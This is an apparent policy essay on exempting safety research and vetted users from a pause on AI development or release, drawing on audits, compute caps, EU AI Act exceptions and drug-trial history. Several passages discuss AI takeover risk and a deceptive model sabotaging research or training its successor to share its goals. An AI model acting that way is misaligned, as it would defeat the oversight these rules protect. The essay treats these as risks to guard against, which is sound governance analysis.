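The AI Futures Project proposes limits on how leading companies use their computing once AI can fully automate software engineering. Each company would have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers, and at least another 25% would go to outside safety nonprofits or to safety research whose code and results the company publishes. At most 5% would remain for everything else, including training more capable models. Auditors with the access of a trusted employee would check that the company had published the research, which is easier than deciding whether it was really about safety.

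This relies on the company's self-interest, because a company that used the safety share to find a better training method would pay the whole cost of the discovery and then hand it to all its competitors.

But if a company had to publish everything, it would keep its newest code out of its safety experiments. Researchers would then test older or simpler systems, and their findings might not apply to the models that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions agreed in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could also ask the auditors to let them withhold more, case by case, as long as they still published any advance in capability. This brings back some of the judgment that publication was meant to remove, because the auditors would have to recognise an advance in capability to apply that condition.

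Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. A team that discovers a new way around a model's safeguards should not have to disclose it before anyone has fixed the weakness. A drafter could let auditors approve a delay of a few months, much as security researchers usually give a software company time to repair a flaw before they publish it.

The customer share has its own loophole, because a company could have a friendly customer use its model to produce training data and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data.

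The more the safety work also advances capability, the less the arrangement slows a company. The AI Futures Project assumed that the 25% spent on safety work would advance capability as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the share of computing that goes to capability research, so halving the share cuts the pace to about 71%. The table applies that formula to a company that used to spend half its computing on capability research, which is Gan's starting point.

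| Part of the safety share that advances capability | Effective share for capability research | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 32% |
| One-fifth (AI Futures Project's assumption) | 10% | 45% |
| One-half | 17.5% | 59% |
| All | 30% | 77% |

A company that turned the whole safety share into capability research would therefore move more than twice as fast as the drafter intended, though still slower than before. The figures leave out what competitors would gain from the published work. This risk is a good argument for the AI Futures Project's advice to start the safety share at about 5% and raise it to 25% only after auditors have learned how companies respond. A 5% share would do little harm even if all of it went to capability.

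However, Gan finds that a regulator should use more of the safety computing early rather than start low, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. In Gan's main scenario, doing so at customers' expense lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. If the starting risk is 25%, the chance falls to 14%. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. A drafter could therefore give a generous share at once to work that does little to advance capability, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour, and start low with experiments that train models.

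In Gan's model, the computing for safety research should come from customers if they can use most of the capacity freed when the research is finished, and otherwise partly from capability research. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, the model favours taking the computing from capability research. A development pause would take it from there anyway, so an exemption for safety research would not have to take any from a hospital that uses existing models.

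### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits how soon a company may use a new model to build better ones, rather than how much computing it may use. Anthropic's is 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to set one of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially, and the AI Futures Project has suggested about nine months.

Anthropic's rule seems to allow most safety research, because Constantin describes it as a bar on research aimed at improving future models. Staff could still test the new model, look for flaws and build filters for it. It is unclear whether they could use the new model to make its successor safer, since a safer successor is arguably an improved one. Amodei's wording for Congress, which Lifland reprints, is clearer because it would bar only work that enhances the capabilities of future models. Both wordings depend on the purpose of the research, and during Anthropic's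 experiment the company itself decides what that purpose is.

The nine-month rule is stricter. Only AIs that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or help with AI research, including safety research. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. One compromise would allow safety research only within the share of a company's computing whose results it publishes.

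A good reason to be strict is that the new model may be untrustworthy. A long wait delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals. A broad exemption for safety research would undo that delay, because a deceptive model could do the most damage when aligning its successor.

A drafter should therefore treat research on a new model differently from research that the model helps carry out. Safety teams need to examine a new model from its first day, but they don't necessarily need it to design their experiments or write their code. An older model that people understand better could do that. Working with a weaker assistant would slow the teams down, which would be a serious setback over nine months when models are improving quickly but would hardly matter over 14 days. If a team can show that only the newest model can do a particular job, the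 regulator could allow that use under close monitoring, provided that people or an older model check the results before anyone applies them to a successor.

The AI Futures Project also expects a waiting period to have more effect if AI research speeds up sharply. That may make the rule easier to agree on, because people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself quickly should expect it to have little effect.

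But a company can easily evade any waiting period by using computers that nobody is watching. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives this as the main reason for requiring companies to account for all their computing, even under rules that don't mention computing. An inspector who sees only the approved projects can't know what the new model is doing elsewhere.

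### How much time these measures buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
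| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The wait delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by nearly twice that, presumably because a wait slows progress more once AI is doing most of the research. The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A company that could release a slightly better model without restarting the wait would be delayed less. The 14-day figures assume that a company follows the rule for years if necessary, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

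Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay to slow progress by only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. The company's other research continues in the meantime, so the training run can use methods improved by six more weeks of work. Final training runs also use only about 10% of the computing that companies spend on research and development, the blogger felipecalerof estimates in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*

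Drafters should be wary of anything a pause leaves out. A rule that stopped every large training run but exempted "research" would lose most of its effect, even if nobody broke it. An exemption for safety research is less dangerous only to the extent that such research produces different knowledge from other AI research, which is what inspectors find hardest to check.

Anthropic's delay could still have some value despite the small figure. Constantin reports that more than 100 staff, including several senior leaders of capability research, are moving to safety work. Six weeks of their work could matter more than the two or three days. But if a pause is meant to slow AI down, delaying one stage of development is a poor way to do it.

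All these numbers are uncertain. Lifland describes the waiting-period figures as medians of wide distributions, and researchers disagree about what drives progress. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, limiting research computing would slow progress more than METR's estimate suggests, and keeping new models out of research would slow it less.

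*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler model, which measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of task length. But the model assumes that AI can't set off rapid progress through better software alone. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable, and many supporters of a pause fear that kind of progress.

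A drafter should not use such models to choose between 60 and 90 days. The finding about the six-week delay is more reliable, because the setback would be small even if the estimate were far off.

### Moving resources once a threshold is crossed

IFP's plan would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and impose no restrictions until a company crossed one. The government would then encourage that company to move staff and computing power into wider use of AI or into safety research.

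IFP counts two kinds of work as safety research. One is making the models themselves safer, which has all the problems of mixed purposes. The other is making society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. Resilience work is much easier to exempt. A team that repairs hospital software or develops a vaccine may use a strong model, but its results don't show anyone how to build a stronger one, and an inspector can look at the repaired software or the vaccine data. A pause could therefore exempt resilience work on fairly light conditions and apply stricter checks to work on the models themselves.

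Waiting for a threshold means that little is lost if the danger never arrives. IFP wants any early measure to be worth having even if automated research proves harmless, and notes that the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its recent models are improving faster than the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speed-up as of August 2026.

The plan does not yet set a threshold, however. IFP leaves open which activities to cover, where the resources should go, whether the government should influence that, and how long officials would have to act. A company might cross the threshold before anyone had agreed on it. The incentives may also be too weak, since a company close to automating its own research could expect to earn far more from continuing than from any subsidy for stopping. A drafter who likes the idea could set a provisional threshold now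 and require any company that crosses it to move to safer work.

### Caps and taxes on research computing

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposed a simpler limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would cap the share of its computing that a company can use for capability research at 15%. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

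Larsen and Dean define capability research broadly, as any work with a positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. Mixed projects therefore count against the cap, and safety research is exempt only if its effect on capability is minimal. This puts the burden on the company, which has an incentive to claim that a project is pure safety research. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition and that there are many edge cases, but argue that the details matter little as long as no company can use exempt work to make large gains in capability.

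The rule may hurt the most useful safety research. A project that trains a frontier model to be more honest would have to compete with ordinary capability research for the same 15%, and a company under commercial pressure would probably cut the safety project first. A drafter could reserve part of the cap for mixed safety projects, perhaps three of the 15 percentage points. The total cap would stay the same, so a company that mislabelled a project would gain nothing overall.

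To check the division, companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs using both AI and people, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In a longer web version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) add that each report should describe a random sample of, say, 30 exempt projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

Random samples are good at exposing large-scale cheating. Suppose a tenth of the supposedly exempt computing is really capability research, and readers can recognise it from the description. A sample of 30 would then have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one such project. If only a fiftieth is mislabelled, the chance is 45% for one report but 97% for six reports over three months. The assumption that readers can recognise these projects may not hold if companies write the descriptions,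 because they would make them as favourable as they could, so the auditor should write them.

Dean and Larsen think that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. They worry most about capability research that companies run on outside computers or misclassify, and point out that this can happen without any intent to deceive. A researcher who wants a project to continue may honestly see it as safety work.

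A tax on research computing is gentler than a cap. The blogger felipecalerof would combine a hard cap on all research computing with a progressive tax below it, and add a limit on individual training runs in case companies evade the other two. Under a tax, companies drop the research least worth paying for and continue the most valuable. But the tax weakens as companies become willing to pay more, and a rate set too low may change nothing. Taxes suit harms that grow gradually, such as job losses, while a catastrophe that must not happen at all calls for a cap. If a tax exempted published safety research, a false claim would cost the government revenue, but under a cap with the same exemption it would let a company do research that the rule forbids.

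Any lasting limit also creates what felipecalerof calls an overhang. Chips and methods keep improving while companies can't fully use them, so progress may jump when the limit ends. Breaking the rule also becomes cheaper and more tempting every year. Exempted research can add to the overhang if it produces methods that companies save for later. Publishing those methods would let everyone see how large the jump might be, but would not make it smaller. The limit should therefore rise gradually when the pause ends instead of disappearing in one day.

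Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on research computing but prefers to block the training or use of new models until their safeguards catch up, because that gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Safety research would then be the way out of a pause, so companies would want to fund it even without a reserved share. But officials would have to judge when the safeguards were good enough, under pressure from companies to approve them. A cap on research computing would require less judgment but wouldn't reward companies for being careful.

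Caps and waiting periods can also work together. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap would slow research at once, and the waiting period would have more effect over the long term. Because elifland is Lifland, the post is not independent support for the AI Futures Project's approach.

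### One exempt international project

Some supporters of a long halt would make a single exception for research on stronger models. Every company would stop, and one international project, under tight control and monitoring, would keep working to build advanced AI safely. Inspectors would have one site to watch instead of dozens, and nobody there would have to race a competitor. The project could also use the strongest models for safety research without a dispute over which company should get the exemption.

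The objection is that a more capable system is dangerous whoever trains it. Scher and colleagues worry that the systems most likely to solve the safety problem are also the riskiest, and this applies just as much to an international project. Having one developer does help. The AI Futures Project imagines three companies that each run a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover every month, which adds up to about 40% over 17 months. One project with the same monthly risk would reach about 16% in that time, but 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) if it continued for five years. A slower, more careful project might have a much lower monthly risk, but nobody can yet measure that risk well enough to rely on this.

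The project would also concentrate power, because whoever controlled it would control the world's only frontier models. Thieves would know where to find those models. Staff from member countries would eventually go home with what they had learned, which would make it easier for a government to leave the agreement and race ahead. The project could publish its safety results for everyone's benefit, but publishing its training methods would help anyone who wanted to break the halt.

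If governments want such a project, they should approve it in stages. It could begin with existing models, which would already support much safety research. Each step to a stronger model should need the consent of an outside body, because the project's scientists would have the same interest in continuing that Japan had in its research whaling. That body should publish in advance which test results would allow the next step and which would stop the work. If its members can't agree on those results, the project should not train anything stronger than existing models.

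## Exempting particular users and uses from a halt on release

Under a halt on release the model already exists, so an exemption only has to settle who may use it and for what. AI companies have some practice at this from restricted release, in which a company gives a model only to approved users, chosen mostly on the basis of who they are. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran such programmes in 2026. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, mostly regulates by use instead. It bans some uses of AI, requires safety assessments before companies sell systems for certain others, and spells out exceptions.

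### Anthropic's vetted users

In early April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let defenders use its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their software for security flaws. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies.

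Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company chose partners by how much damage an attack on them would do. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

This test is based on the needs of everyone who depends on the partner's software. It suits widely used programs, because one repair protects all their users, but it excludes a small hospital, which has to wait for its suppliers to fix their products. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, roughly a thousand times as many as it had admitted by June.

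On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5, for the public, has classifiers that block many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, for vetted partners only, has fewer safeguards. A company using this system can exempt users by removing filters one field at a time, so a cancer laboratory can get more help with biology without getting more help with hacking. Some researchers were to get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards intact, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

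Strong filters also create demand for exemptions. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. Teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The company widened access again on 21 August, this time by limiting what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning tool that large business customers can run on code they own. Mythos 5 scans the code, and the customer gets a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Security companies can build the model into their own products on the same principle. Users can't ask Mythos 5 to write an attack, because they never send it instructions directly. But a list of flaws is also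 useful to an attacker, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how reliably it checks that customers own the code they scan.

Limits on output matter more as the number of users grows. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each organisation with direct access has a 1% chance of letting an attacker in. Going from 50 partners to 200 raises the chance of at least one break-in from 39% to 87%. To give 100,000 organisations access without raising that chance above 87%, Anthropic would have to make each one about 500 times less likely to let an attacker in. Vetting alone is unlikely to achieve that, but a tool that returns only repairs might.

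By late November vetted cyber defenders and life scientists could apply for a newer model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some security customers with existing agreements that Anthropic would store none of their data may keep those agreements until the company can run its automatic checks on records held in the customers' own systems. Their use is harder to investigate afterwards, which is a large concession for a model with reduced safeguards.

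### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels of approval. Daybreak Blue makes some ordinary models less likely to refuse defensive tasks such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply for it. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks on a system to test its defences, and only organisations can apply. Using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval and a verified security setup.

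OpenAI's reviewers may ask about an applicant's security skills, its planned work and the accounts it will use. A contract does not guarantee approval. For individuals, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists identity verification and hardware security keys, physical devices that stop a thief from logging in with a stolen password.

Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell access or build it into products for their customers. The model refuses less only after an administrator enables this for particular staff or projects and the user turns it on for a request, which keeps the exemption out of ordinary work. OpenAI probably can't tell in most cases whether a user has permission to test a given network, though, so it relies heavily on the user's word.

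Governments have also asked for restricted release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By the end of November, OpenAI listed a GPT-5.6 model as available without special approval.

In both programmes the developer chooses who gets access. This gives AI companies power over competition between security firms, since access to the best models is now an advantage (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Developers also choose their testers. Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, September 2026). A drafter should give official testers a right of access, so that they do not depend on the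 developer's goodwill.

### Restricted release during Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's pause on release appears to leave its programmes for vetted users running. Amodei wrote, as quoted by Johnson, that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models", and giving a model to vetted users is not general release. Anthropic was still inviting applications for Mythos 5.2 on 25 November, five days before the essay appeared. It is unclear from Amodei's wording and the access page whether vetted users would also get a newer model during the pause. A company can also restrict a model internally. Johnson reports that Anthropic limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

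A law that pauses release should say whether vetted users may keep access. Their access helps defenders keep up with attackers, but it also lets the company earn money from a model whose filters are not ready. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for Mythos 5.2. The more vetted customers it has, the less it loses by leaving the filters unfinished. The law could allow restricted release but forbid the developer to charge more than the service costs to run, so that the developer still has a strong reason to finish its filters.

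### Need or nationality

The largest withdrawal of access in 2026 came from the government, which restricted access by nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the restriction in a letter to Amodei on 12 June, which Bloomberg published four days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the letter a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals, but strictly it imposed a licence requirement. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence "until further notice" before giving foreign nationals access to either model, and risked civil and criminal penalties if it did not.

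The letter therefore left room for exemptions, but nobody could have used them on the scale required. Anthropic put the number of people with access to Fable 5 in the hundreds of millions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking logins would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's legal note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the rule could also reach internal tools and automated agents that send requests to the model on a foreign employee's behalf.

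The legal basis was also doubtful. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's questions is probably not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. But a skilled engineer can also partly reconstruct the source code of a finished program, and the export rules do not treat handing over the program as a deemed export. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

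Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report described in TechYes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026), but this does not establish that a breach occurred.

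A rule based on nationality is quick to impose, and officials do not have to assess anyone's plans. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). A test of need is also easier for a spy to pass than one based on nationality, because a spy can invent a good reason for wanting the model.

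Still, nationality was a poor guide to danger in this case. The order covered citizens of allied countries as well as those of Russia and China. It would have allowed an American hobbyist to keep using Fable 5, but not a Japanese engineer repairing hospital software. It also did nothing to stop a foreign agency from working through an American's account.

Within two weeks, the government itself began to decide access by employer rather than nationality. Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All the listed organisations were in the United States, however, so Glasswing partners abroad still had no access, even if they had met Anthropic's tests of need and security. Lutnick also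 reserved the right to change the list at any time.

Need and security should decide who gets an exemption, and status should only rule applicants out. A rule could refuse the armed forces and intelligence services of named countries, and companies they control, however strong their applications. Officials would then have to check the ownership of a few hundred organisations, which is far easier than checking the nationality of every user.

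### Exceptions in the EU AI Act

Like a pause, the AI Act's bans and its assessments before sale stop people from using AI, so its exceptions are a useful source of wording. Those for research, live facial recognition by police and urgent use of unassessed systems come closest to what a pause would need.

Article 2 excludes AI built and deployed with scientific research as its "sole purpose" from the Act's scope. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. Researchers do not need permission to rely on either exclusion, and both have applied since February 2025.

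In *npj Digital Medicine*, Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) argue that the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing is blurred. A hospital might run a diagnostic system on live patient data without showing doctors the results. That could count as either, and the Act does not define real-world conditions in general terms. Oddly, the "sole purpose" condition also keeps a commercial tool under the Act even if a university uses it only for research, because its maker did not develop it only for research. A developer trying to avoid the rules might test a system abroad, or split a model into parts that each look harmless.

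The defence is that the Act's preamble commits it to respecting freedom of science, and that most laboratory work can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory. Requiring a permit for every experiment would slow research and overwhelm officials. The exclusion for development ends when a product goes on sale, and other laws, such as those on data protection, apply throughout. The word "sole" also brings many doubtful cases under regulation, since a system that has a commercial purpose as well isn't exempt. Meszaros and colleagues want clearer definitions and guidance, but they also warn that too strict a reading would hinder legitimate research.

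The defence is convincing for products such as diagnostic tools, which mostly do harm when doctors start relying on them. It would not justify the same exception in a development pause, where the research itself is the danger, because a company could build a model solely to speed up its own AI research and claim the exception. The exception makes more sense in a deployment pause, but the drafter should replace "real-world conditions" with something an inspector can check, such as whether the system's output can affect anyone outside the project. The silent hospital system would then count as research until a doctor saw its results.

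**Police facial recognition.** Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with a closed list of exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in 16 listed kinds of serious crime, such as murder and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. In every case the use must be strictly necessary.

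A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance and limit its time, place and targets. In an urgent case police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also assess the effect on people's rights, register the system and notify two regulators of each use. The European Commission publishes yearly totals. These rules have applied since February 2025, but each country decides whether to allow the exceptions, and its police cannot use them until it passes a law allowing them.

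**Temporary use before assessment.** The maker of a high-risk AI system, such as one that controls a water supply, must normally complete a safety assessment before selling it. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a particular system into use earlier for exceptional reasons, including public security and the protection of life, health and key infrastructure. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

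The exception relaxes the procedure but not the standard a system must meet. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, whereas emergency use authorization for medicines lowers the evidence required. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about any authorization, and they have 15 days to object. Police and civil protection authorities may start using a system before getting permission, but they must stop and discard the results if permission is refused. Anyone else, such as a water company facing a flood, must get permission first.

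Article 46 has no practical effect yet, because the assessment it lets authorities waive is not yet compulsory. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Nobody therefore knows how generous authorities will be in granting exemptions, or how long a "limited period" will last.

### The companies' terms beside the law's

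The table compares the two companies' programmes with the two EU exceptions that need permission.

| | Anthropic's Mythos access | OpenAI's Daybreak Red | EU: live facial recognition | EU: use before assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Important software to protect, or legitimate work in security or life sciences | Authorized security testing and research | A listed purpose, and strictly necessary | Exceptional reasons, such as protecting life |
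| Who checks | Anthropic, once per organisation | OpenAI, once per organisation, with extra approval for some models | A court or independent authority, for each use | A national authority, for each system |
| Logging | Data kept for 30 days by default | Approval does not waive data retention | Police notify two regulators of each use | Automatic logs, as for any high-risk system |
| End date | None stated | None stated for approval | Set in each authorization | Limited period during the assessment |
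| Public record | Some partners' names and overall results | Published rules for each tier | Yearly totals from the Commission | Notice to the Commission and member states |

The EU's exceptions are stricter about need because legislators listed the permitted purposes in advance. That works for facial recognition, which does one thing. A general model has too many acceptable uses to list, so a drafter would do better to define the permitted work broadly, as OpenAI does, and add a closed list of forbidden uses. That list should include training other models on the model's answers.

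A security team that sends a model thousands of requests a day also could not get approval for each one. The regulator could approve the team once, rely on logs and filters after that, and require individual approval only for rare, dangerous requests, such as one for a copy of the weights without safeguards. The companies are well placed to keep the logs, because the model runs on their servers and they can record every request as it happens. The AI Act's detailed logging rules for facial recognition systems are among those postponed to December 2027.

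The companies' terms are weakest on end dates. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older cyber model, from its API in February 2027, but it tells customers to move to the strongest cyber model available to them, so their exemption continues after the model is removed. If an exemption under a pause covers only a named version of a model, it ends when that version is withdrawn, and the user has to apply again for a newer one.

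Deciding what to make public is harder, because a list of everyone with access to Mythos would help thieves choose whom to attack. Anthropic described its June partners by industry and number of countries, without naming them. A regulator could also withhold names for security, but it should publish the number of approved organisations in each industry, the reasons for approval, and every withdrawal of approval. It should also give auditors the full list.

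## Making exempted use produce evidence

Logs and public totals help officials catch misuse, but they don't address another problem, which is that exemptions can weaken people's reasons to take part in research. The ban on selling unapproved drugs keeps bad drugs off the market, and it also gives patients a reason to join the trials that show which drugs are bad. A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or the usual care, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. A patient who can get the drug outside the trial has little reason to join and risk being assigned the usual care.

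### Plasma with and without a control group

In April 2020 the Mayo Clinic opened an expanded access programme for convalescent plasma, months before the FDA's emergency authorization. *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (Gustafson, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers planned for 5,000 patients and enrolled 105,717. As *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)* explains, the programme had no control group, so it could not show whether plasma was better than no plasma.

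Britain tested plasma in RECOVERY, a randomized trial of several COVID-19 treatments at 177 hospitals. Between May 2020 and January 2021, researchers assigned 11,558 patients either to usual care or to usual care plus antibody-rich plasma. Within 28 days, 1,399 of the 5,795 plasma patients and 1,408 of the 5,763 patients given usual care alone had died, or 24% of each group. Given the margin of error in *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, plasma could have reduced deaths by about 7% at most. If the American organisers had randomized a tenth of their patients, their trial would have been nearly as large.

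Many of the American hospitals could not easily have run a trial, though. Nearly half had started no trial of any kind in the two years before the pandemic. The programme also gave their patients access to a treatment that many doctors thought promising. But 308 of the 2,239 sites started a late-stage COVID-19 drug trial before the emergency authorization, while only 78 started a randomized trial of plasma. Gustafson and colleagues suspect that some capable hospitals chose expanded access because it was easier, although they don't know how many of the programme's patients those hospitals treated.

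### When patients can skip the trial

The strongest evidence that early access can slow a trial comes from the bone marrow transplants given to about 30,000 women with breast cancer. Doctors gave these women chemotherapy strong enough to destroy their marrow, then restored it with their own stem cells. Many insurers at first refused to pay for the treatment because it was unproven. Patients sued, and 11 states eventually required insurers to cover it (Howard, Kenline and colleagues, 2010, *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?*). Fewer than 10% of the women who had the procedure in the 1990s were in a randomized trial.

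Researchers expected two American trials to enrol about 1,000 women in three years, but it took seven. According to Testing Treatments' *The Struggle for Unbiased Evidence* (2016), the trial's consent form set out a patient's grim prognosis and stated that there was no evidence that transplants were better than standard therapy. Outside the trial, an enthusiastic doctor might tell her that a transplant could save her life.

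In May 1999 researchers presented three randomized trials in which women with breast cancer who had transplants lived no longer than the others. A fourth trial, from South Africa, reported a benefit, but its lead investigator had made up the data. Within a year the number of transplants fell to less than a fifth of its peak. Registry figures in Howard and colleagues imply that American hospitals had been doing roughly 4,000 a year, so each year of delay put thousands more women through a harsh treatment. Later analyses that pooled the trials found a slightly longer time without disease, but also severe harms, including deaths (Droste, Herrmann-Frank and colleagues, 2011, *Ethical issues in autologous stem cell transplantation (ASCT) in advanced breast cancer*).

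Some patient advocates came to regret their part in the campaign for access. In *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, Mayer (2005) describes losing two friends after transplants and argues that the campaign made the trials take years longer.

The case of ddI, an early HIV drug, is less clear. In autumn 1989 AZT was the only approved drug against the virus. The FDA let ddI's maker, Bristol-Myers, give the drug to AIDS patients who could not tolerate AZT or whose disease had progressed despite it, although ddI had completed only phase 1. To protect the larger trials, the company could turn away patients who qualified for them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Widespread Use of Experimental AIDS Drug Approved*.

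By March 1990 about 400 patients a week were entering expanded access and about 45 were entering the trials (Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' "Dear Doctor" Letter Will Warn of DDI-Associated Pancreatitis*). Many of the 400 were too sick to qualify for a trial, so the ratio alone proves little. The fall in trial enrolment is more suggestive. Thomas Merigan of Stanford reported that weekly enrolment in three trials had dropped from between 40 and 60 patients to 11, and he thought expanded access had probably delayed approval.

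Daniel Hoth, who ran the government's AIDS research programme, was not persuaded. He said that the ddI trials had enrolled patients in their first six months as quickly as any earlier AIDS trials, and that AZT had become more popular after studies showed that a lower dose worked. Anthony Fauci, the head of Hoth's institute, blamed the timing, because expanded access got the drug several weeks before the trials did. "That is not a parallel track, that's a head start," Fauci said, according to Pink Sheet's *AIDS Clinical Study Enrollment Should Be Assured Before Expanded Access*. Bristol-Myers thought expanded access had some effect but also blamed news reports about deaths among its patients.

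Nobody could settle the argument about how early access to AIDS drugs affected trial enrolment, because nobody had planned to measure the effect. Levi (1991), in *Unproven AIDS Therapies*, found very little hard data for either side. To protect enrolment and collect the missing data, the government's draft rules for later AIDS drugs required trials to start enrolling before or at the same time as early access. They also required the manufacturer to estimate the effect on enrolment and propose a way to monitor it (National Academy of Sciences' *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*).

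### When exempted patients did supply evidence

Records from exempted patients can help support drug approvals. Polak, Cucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Evidence from Expanded Access Use of Rare Disease Medicines*, count 49 US or EU approvals up to 2018 that relied at least partly on expanded access data. For lutetium-177 oxodotreotide, a radioactive treatment for certain tumours, regulators considered data from 558 expanded access patients alongside a randomized trial of 229. For cholic acid, which treats rare inherited disorders of bile production, all the evidence came from two expanded access programmes with 63 and 22 patients.

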